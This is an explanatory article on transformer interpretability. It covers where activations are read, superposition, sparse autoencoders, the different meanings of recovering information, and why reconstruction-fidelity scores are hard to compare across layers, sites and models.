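# How recoverable information varies across layers, components and architectures

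## What is recovered from a network's activations, and where is it read?

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use in their own computations. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers represent. A single number seldom matches anything a person would name, so researchers build tools to interpret the activations: a probe that tests for one chosen property, an algorithm that searches for the original text, or a small network that breaks the activations into parts. How well these tools work depends on which layer the activations come from and where within that layer they are read. It also depends on what counts as success, because researchers use "recover" to mean at least three different things.

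### One token through a transformer block

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how that vector changes through the network, and most later work assumes this description. The model looks up a learned vector for the token, called the embedding, which starts the residual stream. Each layer then adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

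For example, a text might contain the word "blackboard", split into the tokens "black" and "board", and some lines later the current token might be "black" again. The residual stream at this second "black" enters one of the network's middle blocks.

Attention is the first step in the block and the only one that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head computes a value vector $v_j = W_V x_j$ from the residual stream $x_j$ at the current position and every earlier one. It then averages these vectors to get $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, where the weight $A_{ij}$ expresses how much the current position $i$ attends to position $j$. Finally, it multiplies $r_i$ by an output matrix $W_O$ and adds the product to the stream. In the example, a head that puts most of its weight on the earlier "board" brings information about "board" to the current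 position, which makes "board" more likely as the next token.

Next, the MLP, a small two-layer network, takes the updated stream at this one position and maps it to a wider set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions. It applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, maps the result back to the stream's size and adds it to the stream. The next block starts from this sum.

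This gives three activation sites: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after both outputs have been added to it. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides interpretability tools trained at all three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, two of Google's open language models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers the same sites in the Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

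These names do not specify exactly where a vector is read. In Gemma Scope, "MLP output" means the vector after the normalisation step that Gemma 2 applies before adding the MLP's result to the stream, and "attention output" means the concatenated head results $r_i$ before $W_O$. The choice to read attention before $W_O$ goes back to Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They reasoned that because $W_O$ is linear, the same features should appear on either side of it, while reading before it keeps each head's numbers in a separate slice. Any direction a tool learns there splits into one piece per head, and the lengths of the pieces indicate which heads produce it. This reasoning holds for which features to expect but not for the size of errors. $W_O$ stretches some directions and shrinks others, so an approximation can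 look better or worse after the map than before it.

Each attention or MLP output is added to the residual stream, which carries the accumulated total. Elhage and colleagues calculated that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the preceding blocks contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and everything those neurons pass on has to fit into it. They expected such bottlenecks to be "unusually challenging to interpret". The stream also lacks a privileged basis. One could rotate its coordinates, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing what the model computes, so there is no particular reason for any single coordinate to mean anything.

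Other architectures have different sites to read from. A state-space model has no attention over earlier tokens. It carries information from them forward in a fixed-size memory, the recurrent state, which is updated at every token and can also be read. A vision transformer keeps the block just described but uses patches of an image as its tokens. Each patch can usually attend to all the others, whereas a token in a language model cannot attend to later ones.

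### Features and superposition

A feature here is a concept or variable that the network itself represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features as directions in activation space, so an activation is a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably needs to represent far more concepts than that. The proposed solution is superposition, in which the network uses more directions than dimensions, so the directions overlap.

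Some information is lost when features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features, each either on or off, that share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. If $h$ is 1, only the first feature is on, and if $h$ is −1, only the second is. When both are on, they cancel and $h$ is 0, the same as when both are off. Suppose each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other. A decoder that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance, because the two are rarely on together. The best linear decoder accounts for half, however rare the features are. So superposition works only for features that are mostly off, and a linear probe can miss a good deal of information that a nonlinear decoder would recover.

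Whether trained networks do this on a large scale is in dispute. The original argument relied on polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. But Shi and colleagues point out that each neuron also responds to both of two perpendicular features when they are rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, and argues that the field misread its classic examples. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* gives the essay's preliminary figures for the language model Qwen3-32B. When each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% have one main function and only 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Neel Nanda, who leads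 interpretability work at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay is too generous about what counts as a single meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found experimentally that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as the units of the standard interpretability tool.

Both works study neurons in the MLP, where the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately and so gives the coordinates a special status. The residual stream has no such coordinates, so researchers still have to find the directions there.

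### The sparse autoencoder

The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It is a network with one hidden layer that learns to copy an activation $x$ through a much larger set of units, only a few of which may be active at once. In the form that Lieberum and colleagues use, an encoder computes the strengths and a decoder rebuilds the activation:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

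Each column of $W_{dec}$ is a direction in the dictionary, and each entry of $f(x)$ gives the strength of one direction. Lieberum and colleagues call these learned units latents and keep the word "feature" for what the network represents, a useful habit given that earlier papers used one word for both. The Gemma Scope dictionaries hold between about 16,000 and about a million latents. (A close relative, the transcoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input instead of copying a single activation.)

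Training minimises a sum of two terms. In one of the early papers, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha \|f(x)\|_1$$

The reconstruction term is the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The sparsity term, called the L1 penalty, is the sum of the strengths of all active latents. Gemma Scope replaces the L1 penalty with $\lambda \|f(x)\|_0$, which penalizes the number of active latents regardless of their strength.

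A two-dimensional example shows the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity. Let the activation be $x = (3, 4.5)$, and let the dictionary have no decoder bias and four unit-length directions, $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$, $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_4 = (0.8, -0.6)$. Two latents reconstruct $x$ exactly, as $3d_1 + 4.5d_2$. One latent gives the approximation $5.4d_3 = (3.24, 4.32)$, with a squared error of $0.24^2 + 0.18^2 = 0.09$. Under the counting penalty, the exact code has a loss of $2\lambda$ and the approximate one has a loss of $0.09 + \lambda$, so the single latent has the lower loss when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.09. The researcher's choice of $\lambda$ therefore determines which description of the activation is recovered.

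The encoder has to reach that answer in one pass, and here the choice of $\sigma$ matters. Suppose it measures the overlap of $x$ with each direction, which gives 3, 4.5, 5.4 and −0.3. The usual ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so three latents stay active and their sum, (6.24, 8.82), is about twice as long as $x$. A bias of −4.5 would set the two weaker ones to zero, but it would also cut the strongest from 5.4 to 0.9. Larger encoder weights could restore the 5.4 here, though the encoder would then get the strength of other activations wrong. The L1 penalty makes this worse because it pushes every estimated strength down.

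Two later variants separate choosing which latents are active from estimating how active they are. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest values and zeroes the others; with K = 1 it returns $5.4d_3$. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, zeroes any value below it and leaves any value above it unchanged; with a threshold of 5 on all four latents, it also returns $5.4d_3$. JumpReLU can use three latents for one token and thirty for the next, whereas TopK uses the same number for every token, which is partly why Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU.

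### Three meanings of recovery

Inversion means recovering the input from the activation. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard decoder-only transformer two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token, meaning that the weights for which this fails take up zero volume in the space of possible weights. They also proved that gradient descent does not lead to those weights. Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the states at all positions of one layer. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then fixes that token and moves on to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

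The theorem settles whether the information is there, but recovering it depends on the search. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) used a different search on GPT-2's last-layer states. It recovered about 14% of ten-token prompts exactly with 250 optimisation steps per token, and 84% with 2,000. With a wider list of candidate tokens, the figure reached 97.5%. The states held the same information throughout, so a failed inversion may only mean that the search stopped too early.

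Reconstruction means rebuilding the activation from a small code, as SAEs are trained to do. It can fail where inversion succeeds. If a layer rotates a list of 100 independent numbers that are never close to zero, reversing the rotation recovers the input perfectly. But a code with only five active latents can't closely approximate a typical activation unless the dictionary is astronomically large, because the activation has no sparse structure.

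The reverse also happens. Shi and colleagues place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. When all three are equally active their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), exactly as when none is. A code with no active latents rebuilds that point without error, and no decoder of any kind can say which of the two inputs produced it. (This does not contradict the theorem. If the features are only ever on or off, shifting one direction by a single degree is enough to separate the two cases, so the collision needs exactly the sort of special weights that the theorem sets aside.)

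The third and most ambitious meaning is identification, which requires the latents in the code to be the network's own features. Cunningham and colleagues assume that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown true directions, and they aim to learn a dictionary that contains a direction approximately equal to each one. Inversion gives no evidence of identification, because Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem holds even for a network with random weights, which has not yet learned any concept.

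An SAE can also reconstruct an activation well without recovering the variables the network uses, so good reconstruction is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the network built the earlier activation $x = (3, 4.5)$ from two variables, "French" along $d_1$ and "legal document" along $d_2$. With $\lambda$ above 0.09, the SAE represents $x$ with the single latent $d_3$, and the squared error is 0.3% of the activation's squared length. Someone who reads the texts on which $d_3$ is active will probably label it "French legal documents", and the label will fit. But the SAE has merged two variables that vary separately in the network. If the network had instead used one variable along $d_3$, a code with $d_1$ and $d_2$ would have wrongly split it in two, with no reconstruction error.

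Shi and colleagues make a finer distinction, with six levels of claim about a feature. They separate identification from functional substitution, where the model behaves the same after someone swaps the activation for its reconstruction, and from causal use, where changing the feature changes behaviour by the claimed route. The merged latent could easily pass the substitution test, since (3.24, 4.32) is so close to (3, 4.5) that the swap might hardly affect later layers. One can catch the error in a toy model by looking up the true directions, but there is no list of them for a trained language model.

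## When are fidelity scores from different places comparable?

Without such a list, researchers use fidelity instead. They measure how closely an SAE's reconstructions match the activations, and how well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the reconstructions. Papers report these scores for each layer and site, often as percentages. Most of the scores are ratios whose denominator differs from one site to the next, so 80% at one site can be a much worse result than 80% at another.

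### The measures

The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, divides the average squared error by the error of always predicting the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for an SAE that always returns the mean. Explained variance is 1 minus FVU. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) calls the same quantity as FVU normalised mean squared error. FVU is measured relative to the variance of the activations at a site, so it would stay the same if the activations and reconstructions all became ten times as large.

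The formula averages over all tokens and then divides. Some evaluation code has instead divided for each token and averaged the ratios, but given the result the same name. Averaging the ratios gives a token far from the mean no more weight than one close to it, and the two versions can differ tenfold, as an example below shows.

Cosine similarity measures only the angle between an activation and its copy:

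$$\cos(x, \hat{x}) = \frac{x \cdot \hat{x}}{\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|}$$

Cosine similarity ignores length. If every reconstruction pointed in the right direction but had half the right length, the cosine similarity would be 1, while the FVU would be 0.25 (for activations with a mean of zero). Cosine similarity is also computed without subtracting the mean, so any large component that all tokens share raises it. Suppose a site's activations are (10, 1) and (10, −1), equally often, and the SAE always returns (10, 0). The SAE's output carries no information about which of the two occurred, and its FVU is 1, yet its cosine similarity is 0.995.

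The other measures concern the model's predictions. The loss is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token. As *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) sets out, loss recovered takes three runs on the same text: one with the original activations, one with the reconstructions in their place, and one with the activations set to zero. Then

$$\text{delta loss} = L_{rec} - L_{clean}, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{zero} - L_{rec}}{L_{zero} - L_{clean}}$$

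Delta loss is the absolute increase in loss over the clean model. Loss recovered is scaled by the increase in loss that deletion causes at that particular site.

Both measures use only the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the first is correct, and the reconstruction changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The delta loss is zero even though the model's second choice has changed. KL divergence, $\sum_i P_i \log(P_i/Q_i)$, is the stricter test of whether the model behaves the same, because it compares the whole original distribution $P$ with the new one $Q$. In this example it is 0.42.

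### Large sites and small ones

Suppose the residual stream in some layer has a variance of 100, the MLP output in the same layer has a variance of 4, and an SAE at each site has an FVU of 0.2. The squared error is then 20 for the stream and 0.8 for the MLP output. Since the block adds the MLP output to the stream, replacing the output with its reconstruction adds an error of 0.8 to the stream, or 0.8% of the stream's variance. Replacing the stream itself adds an error 25 times as large. To add as little error, the stream's SAE would need an FVU of 0.008.

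Lieberum and colleagues offer this as a conjecture to explain their results on the Gemma 2 models. In the middle layers, FVU was roughly the same at all three sites, but delta loss was consistently higher for the residual stream. The two measures also rank the sites differently in Qwen3-4B, according to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

FVU is a better guide than raw squared error for comparing two layers of the residual stream, as long as no outliers distort it. Transformers of this kind normalise the stream before each attention or MLP step, so an error's effect on the next step depends roughly on its size relative to the stream. If the stream's variance grows from 100 in one layer to 1,000 in a later one, a squared error of 20 is a serious distortion in the earlier layer but a small one in the later. Raw squared error is the better guide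 for comparing the stream with an MLP output in the same layer.

Delta loss avoids the problem of scale, but it depends on the layers after the site. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) found that reconstructions in later layers preserved the model's output much better than those in earlier layers. As the paper notes, this could mean that the early SAEs are worse, or that the many layers after them amplify a small error. An error that grew by 10% per layer would be almost seven times as large after 20 layers. So a high delta loss early in the network shows real damage to the model's output, but the SAE there isn't necessarily worse than a later one.

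### The cost of deletion

Loss recovered has a different weakness, which appears when deletion does severe damage at one site and almost none at another. The figures below are invented and assume a model with a clean loss of 2.0.

| Site | Loss when deleted | Loss when rebuilt | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 12 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Attention output | 2.1 | 2.05 | 0.05 | 50% |

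The residual stream's SAE has a much higher loss recovered than the attention SAE, but its delta loss is ten times as large. Its delta loss of 0.5 corresponds to a 39% fall in the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token, whereas the attention SAE's 0.05 corresponds to a 5% fall. Deleting the stream removes everything the model has computed so far, so almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. Deleting one attention output leaves the rest of the stream in place, so the attention SAE would have to reduce its delta loss to 0.005 to reach 95%.

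Gao and colleagues ran into this problem with their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents and read the residual stream of GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to deletion, but GPT-4 running on the reconstructions was only as good as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They consider this second measure more natural, and it makes the SAE look much less faithful. Using it requires knowing how loss falls with training compute for that family of models, which outsiders rarely know.

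The score also depends on whether the baseline replaces an activation with zero or with its average. If using the average raised the loss at the residual site in the table to 7 instead of 12, the same SAE would recover 90% instead of 95%.

Loss recovered is still useful for comparing SAEs at one site in one model, where the deletion loss is the same for all of them, but it is hard to interpret across layers. In GPT-2 Small, Kissane and colleagues' attention output SAEs recovered 90% at layer 2 and 89% at layer 11, with an average of 16 and 8 active latents respectively. We can't tell from those percentages alone which reconstruction harms the model's predictions more.

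### Outlier tokens

A few tokens in a text have far larger activations than the rest. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) puts their length at ten to a hundred times that of any other token. The first token of a text is nearly always one of them. Take 99 ordinary tokens, each with a variance of 1, which an SAE rebuilds with an FVU of 0.3, and one outlier with a variance of 1,000, which it rebuilds with a squared error of 1. The overall score is

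$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{99 \times 0.3 + 1}{99 \times 1 + 1000} = \frac{30.7}{1099} \approx 0.028$$

The SAE appears to explain 97% of the variance, but on 99 of the 100 tokens it explains 70%. Averaging the per-token ratios would give an FVU of 0.30.

An outlier can also make an SAE look worse than it is. If the SAE had reconstructed the ordinary tokens perfectly and missed the outlier by 300, its FVU would have been 0.27. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* reports a similar case. Its SAEs reconstructed the outliers poorly, and in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand accounted for essentially all of the error.

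Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the distortion in ten language models by splitting the variance by direction. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which activations vary most, and in the middle layers it carried between 70% and 99.9% of the variance because of the outliers. If $w_1$ is its share, then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{total} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{PC1} + (1 - w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{content}$$

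where "content" means everything outside PC1. The SAEs rebuilt PC1 almost exactly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the reported score is too low by a factor of about $1/(1 - w_1)$. For Qwen-2.5-7B the factor was about 890. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance and left 33% of the content variance unexplained.

This makes comparisons between layers particularly treacherous. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer. Suppose an SAE left 30% of the content unexplained at both layer 12 and the final layer, and rebuilt PC1 perfectly. Its total FVU would be about 0.02 at layer 12 and 0.27 at the end, and a plot of the scores would seem to show reconstruction collapsing in the last layers. (Outlier patches cause the same distortion in some image models.)

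The size of the effect in published SAEs depends largely on how their makers processed the activations. Delisle and Tan found that content FVU was typically about 2.1 times total FVU in Gemma Scope 2 and 99 times in Qwen Scope, a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models. The typical ratio was only 1.02 to 1.05 in the original Gemma Scope and in OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every token to the same length before encoding. When Delisle and Tan scored one of these SAEs on the original activations, the ratio rose from 1.03 to 10.9.

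The remedies aren't interchangeable. The simplest is to leave out the first position. This reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, which also has outliers at other positions. Filtering by activation length works more generally. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* drops any token whose squared activation length exceeds 20 times the median, which is a cutoff of about 4.5 times the median length. On Qwen Scope, Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each removed about 0.8% of the activations and reduced ratios of 92 to 220 to about 1.03.

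The choice of score can reverse how two SAEs rank. Delisle and Tan trained an SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on whitened activations, which they had rescaled to make the variance more equal across directions. Its content error was 39% lower than a standard SAE's, but its total error was 2.4 times as high.

The model depends on the outlier tokens, though, because attention heads use them as a default place to attend to, so they shouldn't be discarded as noise. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 Small the first token had a very low FVU, yet replacing it with its reconstruction raised the loss more than doing so at other positions, because a small relative error on a very large vector is still large in absolute terms. An FVU computed without outliers is the fairer measure of how well an SAE handles ordinary content, but the delta loss reported with it should include every token.

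### Token position

The difficulty of reconstructing ordinary tokens also varies with their position. Gao and colleagues found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct in GPT-2 Small, and they suspect this is because the residual stream has more features to hold as context builds up. Lieberum and colleagues saw a similar pattern at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, but its shape depended on the site. Error started near zero at every site and rose steeply over the first few tokens. It was roughly flat after about 100 tokens for attention outputs and levelled off more gradually for the residual stream. For MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly. They attribute these differences to attention gathering information from much earlier tokens, while MLPs do much of their work on short phrases that need little context.

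The length of the test passages therefore affects the comparison between sites. Gao and colleagues used passages of 64 tokens, Delisle and Tan used up to 128, and Lieberum and colleagues used 1,024. Short passages contain a larger share of easy early tokens, which raises scores for the residual stream more than for the MLP output. To remove the effect of position, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, kept only the tokens after position 200.

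### SAE errors against random errors

Even after controlling for outliers and position, two errors of equal size can have different effects, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. An experiment in March 2024 tested whether SAE errors fall in unusually harmful directions. It used GPT-2 Small and residual-stream SAEs with 32 times as many latents as dimensions, on two million tokens in sequences of 128. For each token, the experimenter picked a random point as far from the activation as the SAE's reconstruction was. The experimenter then replaced the activation with the reconstruction or the random point, and compared how much each changed the model's next-token probabilities.

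In the residual stream, the KL divergence for SAE reconstructions was 2.2 to 4.5 times that for the random points, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

Two obvious explanations for the gap failed. SAEs with an L1 penalty produce reconstructions that are too short, but shortening the original activations to the same length barely changed the predictions. SAE errors at neighbouring tokens could also be correlated and add up, whereas random errors cancel, but the residual-stream ratio at token 32 was still above 2 when only that token's activation was replaced. The gap varied greatly from token to token, with many reconstructions doing no more harm than a random point and others doing far more.

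The write-up suggested that the gap was smaller for attention outputs because replacing one layer's output changes much less than replacing the entire stream. That explains the smaller KL divergence but not the smaller ratio, since the random error at each site was the same size as the SAE error there.

A better explanation starts with the random points. The experiment chose their directions uniformly, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If later layers ignored half of the dimensions, half of a uniform error's squared length would fall where it has no effect. An SAE error confined to the other half would then cause about twice the KL divergence at the same length, without anything being wrong with the SAE. (For small errors, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of their length.)

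Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reran the experiment with more realistic directions. They took the difference between two real activations from unrelated text, or between two random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and scaled it to the length of the SAE error. They avoided directions that lead from the current activation to another, because moving that way subtracts part of the current activation, which they found causes extra damage by itself.

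Against these baselines, the SAE errors no longer looked pathological. At layer 6, they produced nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) supports the correction, since it also found GPT-2 more sensitive to changes towards model-generated activations than to changes in random directions. Engels and colleagues later described the follow-up work as showing that the effect disappears, which is slightly too strong because Lee and Heimersheim still saw considerable variation between layers and left it unexplained.

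So the original ratios are poor evidence that residual-stream SAEs are worse than attention SAEs. They could equally reflect how unevenly the activations at each site are spread across directions. They do show that the same squared error can cause different amounts of damage. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, which Lee and Heimersheim also tested, are further evidence of this, because they generally have high squared error but low KL divergence.

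Within one site, the relationship between FVU and delta loss is more regular. When Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active latents and varied only the dictionary size, the two followed a clean power law. The law differed between kinds of SAE, and at equal FVU, TopK SAEs raised the loss less than the other designs.

### Matching the conditions

To compare two sites, their SAEs must also have the same resources, most importantly the same number of active latents (L0). Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for FVU to their GPT-4 results. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, it gives an FVU of about 0.42 with 32 active latents and 0.34 with 128. A difference of 0.08 between two sites could come entirely from L0.

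Using the same sparsity penalty $\lambda$ at both sites does not equalise L0. In the two-dimensional example with $x = (3, 4.5)$, using the single latent gave the lower loss when $\lambda$ exceeded 0.09. Halving the activation lowers that threshold to 0.0225, so at equal $\lambda$ the site with smaller activations has the sparser code. The safest method, used by Lieberum and colleagues, is to train SAEs with several values of $\lambda$ at each site and plot fidelity against L0. One can then compare the curves at the same L0, or check whether one curve lies below the other throughout.

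Dictionary size should be proportional to the activation's width. Gemma Scope's smallest dictionaries have about 16,400 latents in both models it covers fully, which is 7.1 times the width of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B but 4.6 times in Gemma 2 9B. Equal proportions may not be enough to make scores comparable when the models differ in size. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed L0, larger language models needed more latents to reach the same FVU, and that adding latents helped them less.

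Fidelity scores from SAEs trained on the same number of tokens may not be comparable, because some SAEs need more tokens to converge. In GPT-2 Small, SAEs on earlier layers needed noticeably more, so a short training run puts early layers at a disadvantage. Larger dictionaries also need more. Gao and colleagues estimate that the number of tokens needed grows with the number of latents to the power 0.6, so a dictionary 64 times as large would need about 12 times as many. Gemma Scope's million-latent SAEs, 64 times the size of its smallest, were trained on 4 times as many tokens. If the estimate carries over to Gemma, the largest dictionaries were further from convergence than the smallest.

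Whether normalisation affects fidelity scores depends on how it is done. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations at a site by one constant, which cancels out of the FVU. Gao and colleagues rescale each token separately, which removes most of the outliers' weight and so changes what the score measures. A fair comparison has to score both sites in the same way, even if their SAEs were trained on differently normalised activations.

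The last condition concerns where each SAE reads activations. The squared error of Gemma Scope's MLP SAEs is directly comparable with that of its residual stream SAEs. Its attention SAEs read before $W_O$, so both the activation and its reconstruction must first pass through the rest of the attention step. Delta loss needs no such conversion, because the model carries out that step.

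## Does good reconstruction mean the right features were found?

A good reconstruction score doesn't show that an SAE's latents are the network's own features. Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations, and a large enough dictionary can partly reconstruct activations that contain no features.

Suppose the activations are pure noise in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, and the dictionary consists of 73,728 random directions. The cosine similarity between an activation and a random direction is typically about 0.02, positive or negative. But with so many directions to choose from, the 160 that happen to fit best have an average similarity of about 0.066. If those 160 latents are equally active, the parts of their directions that point along the activation add up, while the rest mostly cancel. With the best overall scaling, the sum explains this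 share of the variance:

$$\frac{(160 \times 0.066)^2}{(160 \times 0.066)^2 + 160} \approx 0.41$$

Another 73,728 random directions would do just as well without sharing a single latent with the first set.

### Synthetic data with known features

Researchers can check latents directly if they make the activations themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data. The paper tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so the number of active latents can vary between tokens. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct each activation from the first part of its dictionary alone as well as from the full dictionary,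 which pushes general features into the early latents.

When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained roughly 70% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, the rarest features were active about 3 times in a million and the most common about 6 times in 100. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, but the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature activity in this data, so an SAE can miss most of the features and still cover much of what is active at a typical moment.

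*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and most belong to hierarchies, as "golden retriever" belongs under "dog". The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because the paper assumes that a language model also has more features than any SAE has latents. The benchmark scores each latent as a detector of its closest feature using F1, which is 1 if the latent is active exactly when the feature is. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Linear probes trained with the correct answers averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the SAEs missed information that was easy to read from the activations.

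Reconstruction was a misleading guide to which SAE had found the features. The matching pursuit SAE reconstructed best, but its latents matched the true features poorly. This SAE picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what is still unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its match to the features got worse. They conclude that it exploits chance overlaps between directions, much as the random dictionary does with noise.

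Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark. A TopK SAE with an L0 of 20 and a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 100 both explained about 89% of the variance, but the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.49 for BatchTopK. Matryoshka came last in their tests, although it had come first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's, which did not include TopK. The two groups trained their SAEs and measured recovery in different ways, so it is still unclear which design finds features best.

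### SAEs with random parts

Without a list of true features for a real language model, Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE scores when it can't learn part of its dictionary. They trained three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions keep their random starting values and the encoder learns when to use them.
- With a frozen encoder, each latent responds to a random projection of the activation, and training sets only its threshold and its direction.
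- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

They trained these dictionaries on the residual stream at layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, which has 32. Each had 32 latents per dimension.

Two of their measures are sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing finds the single latent that best separates texts with some property, such as a language or a sentiment, from texts without it. The score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that latent, and guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for "Paris", for example, with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves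 other facts unchanged.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| Site | SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |
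| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | Fully trained | 0.887 | 0.806 | 0.512 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.812 | 0.758 | 0.509 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.555 | 0.730 | 0.493 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.492 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 | Fully trained | 0.805 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.519 |
| | Frozen decoder | 0.426 | 0.689 | 0.491 |
| | Frozen encoder | 0.424 | 0.713 | 0.492 |

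The frozen decoders in the table use random directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations. With uniformly random directions, explained variance at layer 12 was 0.43, close to the 0.41 calculated for noise. (The closeness is partly luck, because real activations aren't noise and the encoder was trained.)

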